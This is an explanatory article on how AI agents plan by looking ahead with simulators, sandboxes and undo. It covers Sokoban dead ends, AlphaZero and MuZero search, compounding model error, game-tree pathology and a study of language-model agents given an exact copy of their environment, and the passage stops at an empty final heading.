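# Planning with simulators and undo: when AI agents can rely on looking ahead

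## What looking ahead requires, and three ways to make mistakes cheap

Lookahead is a way of choosing an action by predicting what each of several options would lead to and taking the one with the best predicted result. Chess programs choose their moves this way, and so do many AI agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose actions toward a goal. Most recent agents consist of a language model (the technology behind chatbots) with access to tools, and they fill in web forms, run commands on computers and change databases. A chess program can examine a million losing moves without playing any of them. An agent working on a company's live database can't experiment as safely unless somebody gives it a way to do so. If it tries out a deletion to see what happens, the records may be gone for good. Whether an agent can rely on lookahead therefore depends on how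 good its predictions are and how much harm a mistake does while it is still searching.

### Predict, score, act

The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. The environment, meaning whatever the agent's actions change, is at each moment in some state: the position of the pieces, the page in the browser, the contents of a disk. The agent picks an action. A transition function fixes which state comes next, or how likely each of several next states is, and a reward function attaches a number to the step, high for good and low for bad. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the return of a sequence of actions as

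r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᴷ·r_K

where r₁ is the reward one step from now, r₂ the reward two steps from now and so on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The agent wants this sum, on average, to be as large as possible. Lookahead estimates it for a limited number of steps, the horizon. Whatever lies past the horizon drops out of the comparison unless the agent adds a guess about it, so a move that earns a little now and ruins everything at step six looks fine to an agent that plans five steps ahead.

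*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that predicts the results of its options before acting on the website. At each page, a language model proposes a few actions. In the paper's example, these are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", and typing "Disk" into a text box. For each action, a language model briefly describes how the page would change, suggests what the agent might do next, and describes the result of that too, which gives a horizon of two actions. A language model then scores each predicted sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages over several predictions and scorings. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it, reads the real page that loads, and runs the whole loop again. Control engineers call this pattern model predictive control.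 Looking at the real page after every step corrects many wrong predictions, but this helps only if the agent can still recover from the action it has just taken.

### Simulators, sandboxes and undo

If an agent performs an action to find out what it does, it ends up in a new state and can no longer try a second action from the old one to compare them. Moerland and colleagues call this irreversible access, meaning that each new trial has to begin where the last one ended. Search needs what they call reversible access, where the agent can query any state in any order. In a game with four possible moves per turn, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences of ten moves, and an agent that can only go forward sees one of them. It can still learn over many attempts, as much of reinforcement learning does, but it makes real mistakes while learning.

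Engineers can supply the missing access in three ways. The first is a simulator, a program or model that returns the result of an action without performing it in the real environment. An exact simulator follows the same rules as the environment, as a chess engine does. A world model is a simulator learned from data, and it can be wrong, usually more so the further ahead it predicts. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that predicts the next page before clicking "Purchase" and revises its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge. System administrators have used simulators for years. Terraform, which sets up servers from a written configuration, has a preview command that lists the changes it would make without making them. HashiCorp's manual page, *terraform plan command*, warns that the real effect can differ from the predicted one if something else changes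 the system between the preview and the real run.

A sandbox runs the action on an isolated copy, so the agent can observe the result, such as a program crashing, instead of predicting it. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *Sandbox*, describes a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software from accessing system resources it isn't authorized to use. However, the copy may differ from the original, and the isolation may be incomplete. A container, a common kind of sandbox, separates a program from the rest of the machine but not from outside services that the agent can log in to. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, a blog post by miclchen, points out that an agent in a container with a Gmail connection can still send emails.

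With undo, the agent performs an action in the real environment and then reverses it. An action is reversible if the agent can get back to the earlier state without too much time, effort or money. Sometimes it can do this with ordinary actions, such as taking an item back out of a shopping cart. Otherwise it needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the earlier state, and a way to restore it, called a rollback. A search that returns to an earlier state to try something else is backtracking. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every user prompt, and the user can later rewind the files that the agent edited. The rewind does not cover changes the agent made with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), so a file it deleted that way stays deleted. Undo also differs from the other two methods because the mistake actually happens, and people or programs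 can react to it before it is reversed.

Theorists draw finer distinctions between kinds of access. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from an agent that can only play each episode from the beginning. A "local simulator" lets the agent return to any state it has already visited, and a "global simulator" lets it try any action from any state. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) proved that an agent with a local simulator can learn a broad class of problems from a manageable number of trials, assuming only that the correct estimate of each action's long-run value is among those it considers. Earlier guarantees for agents without resets needed considerably stronger assumptions. Mhammedi and colleagues also note that AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, and its successors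 use a local simulator both in training and during play.

### Sokoban and the dead end

Sokoban, a puzzle game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981, is the standard example of an environment in which some mistakes are final. The player moves around a warehouse, a grid of walls and floor squares, and has to push every box onto a storage square. Each move is one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free; otherwise nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes, and pushing one out of a corner would require standing inside a wall, so a box in a corner stays there. If the corner is not a storage square, the level can no longer be solved.

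Such a position is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) cites the danger of dead ends as a main reason for studying reversibility. But an irreversible action doesn't always lead to a dead end. Pushing a box into a corner that is a storage square can't be undone either, and it may be the right move.

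Some pushes in Sokoban can be reversed, even though the player cannot pull boxes. On open floor, the player can walk round the box and push it back. Restoring the exact position after one push takes nine moves: four to reach the far side of the box, one to push it, and four to return to the starting square. *PACE* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the difference when it contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can reverse any mistake, and attributes the difference to the missing pull. But once a box is pushed against a long wall, it can only slide along the wall, so ordinary moves cannot reverse that push. Some versions of the game also have an undo function, which gets the player out of any dead end by restoring an earlier position. Whether a state is a dead end therefore depends on what the agent can use besides the ordinary moves.

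DeepMind used the game to test lookahead in 2017. *Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which agents had a single attempt at each newly generated level, which pushed them to try out strategies on predicted futures before moving anything. The technical paper, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), reports that agents without lookahead did poorly, solving fewer than 60% of the levels after a billion training steps.

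### One decision in numbers

Take an action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. An agent could clear old files off a disk, say, and one time in ten it would delete something that somebody needed. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting blind is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

so an agent that cannot look ahead should leave the disk alone, even though the action goes well nine times out of ten.

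Now suppose there is a perfect test, in a simulator or a sandbox, which costs 1 and always shows whether the action would go wrong. The agent pays for the test every time, acts in the good cases and holds back in the bad ones. That is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. (The agent should be willing to pay anything up to 9 for such a test.)

Real tests miss things. Let the test miss a share m of the bad cases, and let it raise no false alarms. Bad cases come up one time in ten and each miss costs 200, so the value is

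8 − 0.1 × 200 × m = 8 − 20m

which is above zero only if m is below 0.4. An agent that trusts a test which catches half of all disasters ends up at −2, worse off than if it had done nothing.

With undo the agent acts blind and tries to repair the damage if there is any. Suppose the repair works with probability q, in which case it turns the loss of 200 into a cost of 2. The value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (2q + 200 × (1 − q)) = −11 + 19.8q

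and this pays only if q is above about 0.56. A perfect undo is worth 8.8, slightly more than the perfect test, because the agent pays for it only when something has gone wrong.

Two safeguards that are too weak on their own can be good enough together. A test with m = 0.5 gives −2 and an undo with q = 0.5 gives −1.1, but an agent that tests first and uses the undo when the test misses a bad case gets 2.95. This assumes the two fail independently. If the test misses exactly the cases the undo cannot repair, the value drops back to −2. That could easily happen in practice. If the simulator models only the agent's own files and the undo restores only those files from a backup, neither covers an email the agent sent along the way.

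### Tests and repairs that partly work

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured m for a lightweight check that inspects a shell command before an agent runs it. The simplest version tests only whether the command is well formed and whether the program it names exists. On a set of 9,930 commands, it never rejected a valid one but caught only half of the invalid ones, so m = 0.5, which is too high to break even. A fuller version also compares the command's options with the program's help text. It missed only 4.2% of the invalid commands but rejected 10% of the valid ones. False alarms make the agent forgo good actions, so with a false-alarm rate f the value becomes 8 − 9f − 20m, which is about 6.3 here. When the possible loss is twenty times the gain, an over-cautious check is much better than a lenient one.

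The payoffs of 10 and 200 are made up, and many invalid commands only print an error message. The simple version's 50% also partly reflects the test set, which had equal numbers of four kinds of error, two of which that version always catches. More importantly, Althoubi's check does not test whether a valid command is the right one, so a correctly spelled command that deletes the wrong folder passes.

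A simulator that is accurate on average can also lead an agent to a bad decision. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has 50 time steps to reach a goal. The direct path takes 10 steps and crosses thin ice. Half the time the agent falls through and is stuck until the end, so the expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps. A detour takes 20 steps, so it is the better choice. But a typical world model, trained to minimize squared error, predicts the average of the two outcomes on the ice, a state somewhere between crossing and falling that never occurs. A planner that relies on this single prediction can't detect the risk of falling, so it takes the direct path.

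On four simulated tasks with hazards of this kind, Chowdhury and colleagues' planner succeeded in 70.1% of attempts with one predicted future and 91.4% with eight separate ones, with no further gain from 16 or 32. Giving the one-future planner about twenty times as many candidate plans to search helped on only one of the four tasks, which makes sense, because more search cannot recover an outcome that the prediction has averaged away. But on three other tasks, in which the agent had to move objects, the planner did badly even apart from the hazard and lost to simpler learned policies.

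Undo also comes in degrees, most obviously in cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) define reversibility by whether the agent can reverse an action within a given budget. In their shopping example, every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart costs 1 to reverse. Reversing an order that has shipped costs at least 12, because the agent must return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart. The worst case has no upper limit, because the item may sell out, perhaps repeatedly, before the agent gets it into the cart. Canonaco and colleagues argue that only a small guaranteed budget bounds the cost of recovery, and that an agent may need human approval for an action without one.

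Some effects cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The agent must have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state, which is why deleting a public message does not undo it. A sent email or a payment is an external effect, a result outside the state that the agent's system can restore. The agent can often still take a compensating action, such as issuing a refund, which offsets the earlier action without erasing it. Restoring can also do damage, since putting back the saved version of a file erases whatever a colleague has written in it since.

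How far an agent can rely on lookahead depends on whether the prediction is right where an error would change the choice, how many steps ahead it goes, and who else acts in the same environment while the plan is under way. It also depends on exactly what the agent can restore afterwards and, if the trial runs in a sandbox, on who has checked the isolation.

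## Board games: searching with exact rules and with learned ones

Board games are among the easiest environments to look ahead in. The rules fit into a short program, so the simulator is exact, the agent can easily copy any position, and every game ends with a clear score. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), relied on all three properties. Its 2019 successor, MuZero, searched without the rules, using a world model it had learned from play. The two make a clean comparison because MuZero kept most of AlphaZero's search and mainly replaced the simulator.

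### Monte Carlo tree search

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. It learned by playing against itself, with a final score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final score, called the value. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by this network. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on those that look good.

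For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores the number of visits N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the positions it has reached through that move, and the network's probability P(s,a). One round of the search, called a simulation, starts at the current position. In the selection step, the program moves down the tree, each time taking the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

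where N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from s together. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second favors moves that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the MuZero paper, set c to 1.25 plus a term that hardly matters in searches of ordinary length.

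Suppose values run from 0 (lost) to 1 (won) for the player whose turn it is, and the search has made 16 visits in total to the moves from a position. Move A has P = 0.6, 11 visits and an average value of 0.50. Move B has P = 0.3, 4 visits and an average of 0.48, and move C has P = 0.1, 1 visit and an average of 0.30. The formula gives 0.75 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.55 for C, so the next simulation tries B, even though A has the higher average.

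When the program selects an untried move, it uses the rules to compute the resulting position and adds that position to the tree (expansion). The network then returns move probabilities and a value for the new position (evaluation). In the backup step, the program goes back along the path, adding one to every visit count and updating every average. If the simulation through B returns 0.18, B's average drops from 0.48 to 0.42 and the formula again gives A the higher score, 0.76 to 0.68. After about 800 simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a single lucky evaluation can raise a move's average but can't give it a high visit count.

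According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero needs the rules in this loop to compute the position after a move, determine which moves are legal, and detect when a game is over.

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, shows how much search adds. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The program was rated 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without lookahead, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Some of the network's strength came from lookahead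 during training, which had pushed it toward the moves that search selected.

A program with an exact simulator still has to choose which positions to simulate. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, examined 70 million. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

### MuZero's learned model

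MuZero has no simulator of the board. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part computes move probabilities and a value from the hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position. The search then runs as before, with hidden states in place of positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the three parts together on stretches of five moves from real games, correcting the predicted rewards, move probabilities and values. This training does not require the hidden state to record where the pieces are.

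MuZero still gets the legal moves for the current position from the real game. Inside the search, it isn't given the legal moves and can continue past checkmate, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, searching with its learned model also worked as well as searching with AlphaZero's exact simulator, even at up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches in training. MuZero set a new record on 57 Atari video games, but more search helped only up to about 100 simulations per move, and beyond that, scores fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

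An agent that plans with a learned model still needs somewhere to learn where mistakes do little harm. MuZero learned by playing in the real environment, for 20 billion frames in the case of Atari, and it played badly for much of that time. In a game, the only loss from bad play is computing time.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) later compared MuZero's models with the real environment on three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. Predictions of the total reward were almost exact for short horizons and got steadily worse as the horizon grew to 5 or 10 steps. Across every possible sequence of 4 or 8 actions from a sample of states, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also very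 inaccurate at evaluating the better play that the same agent learned later. Such a model is least reliable on the new plans that a search is supposed to find.

To test what this means for planning, He and colleagues replaced the network's move probabilities with equal ones, so that the search favored no move in advance. Searching with the learned model then failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout, and on the pole it did much worse than searching with the exact rules. With the original probabilities, search improved on the network's own choices for the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout. The P in the selection formula therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to behavior that the model predicts well. The experiment was a harsher test of the model than MuZero's normal use, because it also replaced the learned values with random play inside the model. It included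 no board games, and the result in Go suggests that a model can be good enough if the agent has played a great many games similar to those it will search.

### Simulators that a language model writes

More recently, researchers have had language models write the simulator as code. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model recorded steps from an Atari game and a short description of its objects and layout, and asked for a Python program that computes the next state. To test the program, they started it and the real game from the same saved state, held each candidate action for 8 frames (16 in Skiing), and counted the prediction as correct only if the player's figure ended up on exactly the same pixel in both. A second language model then used these predictions to choose the agent's actions.

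On the maze game Montezuma's Revenge, the program correctly predicted the results of 48.7% of the actions the agent chose. PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small pieces of code, did so for 0.3%. Yet the agent reached five of eight subgoals with either simulator. It also reached five when its predictions came from the real game, so the limiting factor was probably the language model choosing the actions. When Claude 4 Sonnet chose the actions, the agent reached all eight subgoals with exact predictions and five with every learned simulator, including one in which the language model predicted the next state itself. Each result comes from a single run, and the agent returned to a checkpoint whenever it lost or got stuck, so wrong predictions did little harm.

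The programs were also less accurate in unfamiliar situations, as MuZero's models were. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, accuracy fell from 51% on the recordings used to build the program to 16% on states from random play. It fell from 67% to 16% in Alien but hardly fell in Assault.

Across 56 comparisons, the agent did better with the more accurate simulator in 16, equally well in 28 and worse in 12. In Alien, one of those 12, Mind-Studio's program was right 55% of the time and PoE-World's 16%, but the agent collected 4 eggs using Mind-Studio's program and 21 using PoE-World's. Dong and colleagues point out that a program's average accuracy can be high because it gets easy predictions right, such as what happens if the player does nothing, even if it makes errors about sideways movement. Their programs are also deterministic, so they cannot represent enemies that move at random. In Skiing,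 the agent scored zero even with exact predictions, because it considered only turns of 16 frames or more, which steer the skier too far.

### How small errors add up

A short calculation bounds how far prediction errors can grow. The total variation between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose a world model's predictions are off by at most e in total variation at every step, whatever the state and action. If e = 0.02, the model gives an event with a true probability of 30% a probability between 28% and 32%. Suppose also that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the plan runs for H steps.

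The first reward depends on the current state, which the agent knows, so its prediction has no error. After one step, the predicted and the real distribution over states differ by at most e. The next step adds at most another e, and it can't enlarge the difference that was already there, because running two distributions through the same transition can only bring them closer together or leave them as far apart. After t steps the difference is at most t·e, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at that point is off by at most t·e as well. Adding up the steps gives

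0 + e + 2e + … + (H − 1)·e = e·H(H − 1)/2

With e = 0.02, the value of a 10-step plan is off by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. For a 50-step plan, the bound is 24.5 out of 50, which is about 27 times as large for five times as many steps.

The loss from a bad choice can be twice as large, because the model may overrate one plan and underrate another. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a general version of this. In the example, choosing by the model costs at most 1.8 out of 10 over ten steps but up to 49 out of 50 over fifty, which is hardly a guarantee at all. (The more plans a search compares, the likelier it is to settle on one that the model overrates.)

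Dead ends come fairly close to the worst case. For example, an agent might earn 1 at every step but have a 2% chance per step of entering a dead end, where it earns nothing from then on. A model that leaves out the dead ends predicts a total of 50 over 50 steps, while the real average is about 31.8. If the agent instead lost a single reward each time and then returned to the predicted course, the error would be at most 0.02 for each step after the first, or 0.98 in total. Errors therefore grow with the square of the horizon only where their consequences last. With exact rules, e is zero, so errors don't grow. AlphaZero and MuZero replan from the real state after every action, so any errors start accumulating from zero again each time.

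### Why planning less far ahead can be better

A shorter horizon reduces this error, but the agent then ignores everything beyond that horizon. In the 50-step problem, an agent that plans H steps ahead could lose up to 50 − H from the steps it ignores and up to e·H(H − 1) from the model's errors in the steps it plans. With e = 0.02, the sum is 49 for the full horizon, about 42 for a horizon of 10, and lowest, at 37, for a horizon of 25 or 26. The full horizon gives the lowest sum only if e is below about 0.01.

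Jiang and colleagues proved a bound of the same shape for agents that estimate their model from data. They shortened the horizon by lowering γ, the factor that discounts later rewards, so that the agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. They explain the benefit as protection against overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 ways to assign an action to every state. If only the immediate reward counts, just one of them can be best (ties aside), whatever the transitions between states. With γ close to 1, at least 256 can be best, depending on the estimated transitions, so a few misleading observations can easily change which one the agent picks.

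In 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size, the true γ was 0.99, but agents did best on average when they planned with a much lower one. The best γ rose as the number of recorded runs increased from 5 to 50. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with tree search on a benchmark task with hidden information. The simulator was exact, but a limited number of simulations gave only a rough estimate of future outcomes. An intermediate search depth worked best, and that depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

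With an exact model and enough computing time, the only benefit of a shorter planning horizon is that it saves computation. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes this for a battery operator with perfect information about the future. Profit rises as the operator plans further ahead, until more information adds nothing.

Recent learned models are still far from this. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that, on four simulated control tasks, the best planning horizon for a world model was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the standard 6, and planning took more than three times as long. Accuracy over one step is also not a safe guide to how well a model plans over many. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of another world model on a task with distant goals, and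 the version with the smallest one-step error planned worst. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so the comparison doesn't show why that version did worst.

### When deeper search misleads even with exact rules

An agent that knows a game's exact rules can still score positions wrongly. Unless its search reaches the end of the game, it has to score the positions where the search stops. Minimax, the classic method for two-player games, treats these scores as correct and works backward from them, assuming that the agent always picks the move with the highest score and the opponent the one with the lowest. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that for an infinite family of games, minimax gets worse as it looks further ahead and its choices approach random ones, an effect called game-tree pathology.

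In the simplest of these games, wherever a choice matters, one move wins and the other loses. Suppose the scoring rule labels each position as won or lost and has an independent 10% chance of being wrong each time. An agent that compares the two next positions directly picks the winning move 90% of the time. This falls to 86% if it looks two moves ahead, 83% for three moves, 77% for four and 73% for five. One reason is that after a winning move, both of the opponent's replies leave the agent winning, but minimax scores the move as a win only if both labels are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. As depth increases, the agent's two moves become more likely to get the same score, and then it has to guess.

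Nau noted that the effect did not seem to occur in chess or checkers. The usual explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), is that the values of nearby positions depend on each other. A player who is a queen up will usually still be winning after most moves, so the true values do not alternate as they do in Nau's games. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, found that the effect also disappeared when the program could recognize wins at various depths instead of only at the bottom of the tree.

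Looking further ahead sometimes hurts in real games too. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle. The risk was greatest in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between neighboring positions and a scoring rule with few distinct values.

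Monte Carlo tree search averages the values below a move instead of taking the highest and lowest, but it can still choose worse moves when it searches more. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, generated artificial games and varied how many of the alternatives to a good move lose. When all the alternatives lost, UCT, a common form of the search, chose worse moves after more simulations. When only half lost, the effect almost vanished. For games where every alternative loses, they also proved that the effect can occur even if every score is correct, provided the search spreads its visits very evenly. Deep in such a tree, the shares of won and lost positions are nearly the same below a good move and a bad one, so the averages no longer show which move is better.

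They did not show this in a real game or with a network like AlphaZero's, which concentrates the search on a few moves. In chess, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring how decisions change with the amount of search before relying on the method in a new setting.

If an agent makes worse decisions when it searches deeper, that alone does not show which problem it has. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program for Pokémon battles that also made worse decisions when it looked too many turns ahead. The paper calls the game pathological in Nau's sense but explains the decline differently. For every additional turn, the program has to guess what the opponent will do, what the opponent's hidden Pokémon are like and which random numbers will come up, so each guess rests on earlier ones. A better scoring rule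 would not remove these errors, because they are in the predicted future.

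## Agents given an exact copy of their environment to test actions in

Some agents can test actions in an exact copy of their environment. Copying a board position takes almost no time, but copying ordinary software while it runs used to be slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that copies a running chip-design session, including its memory and files, in about one second instead of 86.5.

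AlphaZero follows a fixed procedure for searching with its exact simulator. Most language-model agents with an exact copy of their environment receive it as a tool, and must decide for themselves when to use it, what to try in it and how to interpret the result. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this.

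### A choice between the real environment and the copy

On each turn, the agent names up to three actions and chooses to run them in either the real environment or the copy. If it chooses the copy, it gets up to three images of what happened, always including one of the final state. Simulated and real results go into the same record, which the agent can use later. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or has used 15 turns.

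The agents worked on four tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid of ice to reach a gift box without falling into a hole. In Navigation, it moves through a photorealistic indoor scene in half-meter steps and tries to get close to a target, which it may first have to find. In PrimitiveSkill, it moves objects with a robot arm, using commands such as "pick" and "place" with coordinates. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The published rates imply 64 episodes each of FrozenLake and Sokoban, 300 of Navigation and 256 of PrimitiveSkill, so the overall averages depend mostly on Navigation and PrimitiveSkill.

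Qian and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text: four from OpenAI, two from Meta's Llama 4 family and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. They ran each model in three modes. When the copy was hidden, they left it out of the prompt. When it was optional, they explained it in the prompt, gave examples and let the agent choose whether to use it. When it was compulsory, they told the agent to try its actions in the copy before taking them for real. The table gives the share of episodes in which each model succeeded and how often it used the copy when that was optional.

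| Model | Copy hidden | Copy optional | Copy compulsory | Episodes with at least one use (optional mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
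| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

When using the copy was optional, six of the nine models did worse than without it, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better. Llama-4-Maverick lost the most, 8 points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest loss as 5%. It also used the copy in nearly every episode, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rarely used it, lost nothing on average. When the models had to use the copy, all nine did worse than without it.

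With the optional copy of the environment, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, but fell by 3 points on Navigation. Over all 684 episodes, GPT-5 gained about 6 successes and GPT-5-mini about 14. These gains are small for a comparison with one run per episode, so it is safer to conclude only that the copy did not hurt the GPT-5 models' performance.

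### How often the copy helped or hurt

Qian and colleagues put the share of misused predictions at about 15%. The closest figure in their tables is the share of episodes that an agent solved when the copy was hidden but failed when it was optional, which averages about 14% over the nine models. On average, agents solved another 11% or so when the copy was optional but failed them when it was hidden.

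Most of these reversals can't come from misuse of the copy, though. In Navigation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the copy in just one of 300 episodes, yet the comparison counts the copy as hurting it in 47 episodes and helping it in 46. Nearly all of those differences must come from chance or from the longer prompt, because the agent ran a simulation in at most one of those episodes. The 15% is therefore a poor measure of how often agents misread or misapply what they see in a simulation.

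The evidence for an overall decline is stronger. For the seven models outside the GPT-5 family, about 760 episodes changed from success to failure and about 550 from failure to success, a difference too large to be due to chance.

### Questions about pictures

The paper also covers four sets of visual questions, for example about how objects in a photo are arranged. The simulator for these was Wan2.1, a learned model that generates short videos from a text request, and its frames sometimes contained errors. Giving models the option to use it changed each model's average accuracy by at most one point. Five of the nine models called it on fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. Ignoring the simulator may have been sensible, since it could be wrong or unhelpful. These results are therefore weak evidence of what agents do with an exact copy.

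### Deciding, reading and acting

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three steps: deciding when to simulate and what to try, interpreting the result, and acting on it. They read 60 cases in which the copy seemed to help or hurt, drew up eight reasons for each outcome, and had GPT-4o label the remaining cases. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on the main reason in 49 of the 60.

In the agent tasks, simulations helped mostly with planning and with understanding the current state. When they hurt, the agent often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. In other cases, it misinterpreted the result or lost track of the goal. Episodes with more simulations also succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign of confusion, which seems plausible, but the same pattern would appear if agents simulated more in harder episodes.

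Interpreting a test's result is a separate skill from running the test. In Sokoban, an exact copy correctly shows that a push would leave a box in a corner, but the agent has to recognize that the level would then be lost. In the disk-cleaning example from the first section, an agent that ran a perfect test but misread 40% of the bad results would do no better than by doing nothing.

The labels may also be wrong, because GPT-4o had to say how the copy caused the difference between a run without it and a run with it. If many of these differences were due to chance, some of the explanations wrongly attribute them to the copy.

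### What else could explain the losses

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, cites the study as a warning that giving agents a simulator is not enough. The results support this warning, but they are weaker evidence that poor judgment about simulation is the main reason.

One problem is the turn limit, because in the published algorithm a simulation uses up one of the 15 turns, just as a real move does. When GPT-4o-mini had to use the copy, it averaged 13.9 simulations and 14.7 turns per Navigation episode, which left less than one turn for moving. Its success rate there fell from 26% to 5%, and better judgment about the simulations could hardly have prevented that. The number of turns rose for every model when the copy was compulsory, from 7.7 to 11.3 for GPT-5, according to Qian and colleagues' own table, although they write that it did not differ meaningfully between modes. The turn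 limit doesn't explain everything, because on the robot-arm task GPT-5 had more turns left for real moves with the compulsory copy than it used without one (about 9.6 against 6.9), and its success rate still fell from 19% to 9%.

The prompts also presented the copy as less reliable than it was. The FrozenLake instructions call its output "predictive, not authoritative", and the Navigation instructions warn that reality may differ. Qian and colleagues complain that agents often discount the simulator's output, but the prompts had told the agents to do so.

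Without the copy, no model solved more than 6% of the Sokoban levels, so the copy could barely lower scores there. GPT-5-mini already solved 86% of FrozenLake without it, which left limited room for improvement. The models date from 2024 and 2025. They had not been trained to use the copy and were told about it only in the prompt.

### Real screenshots of the future

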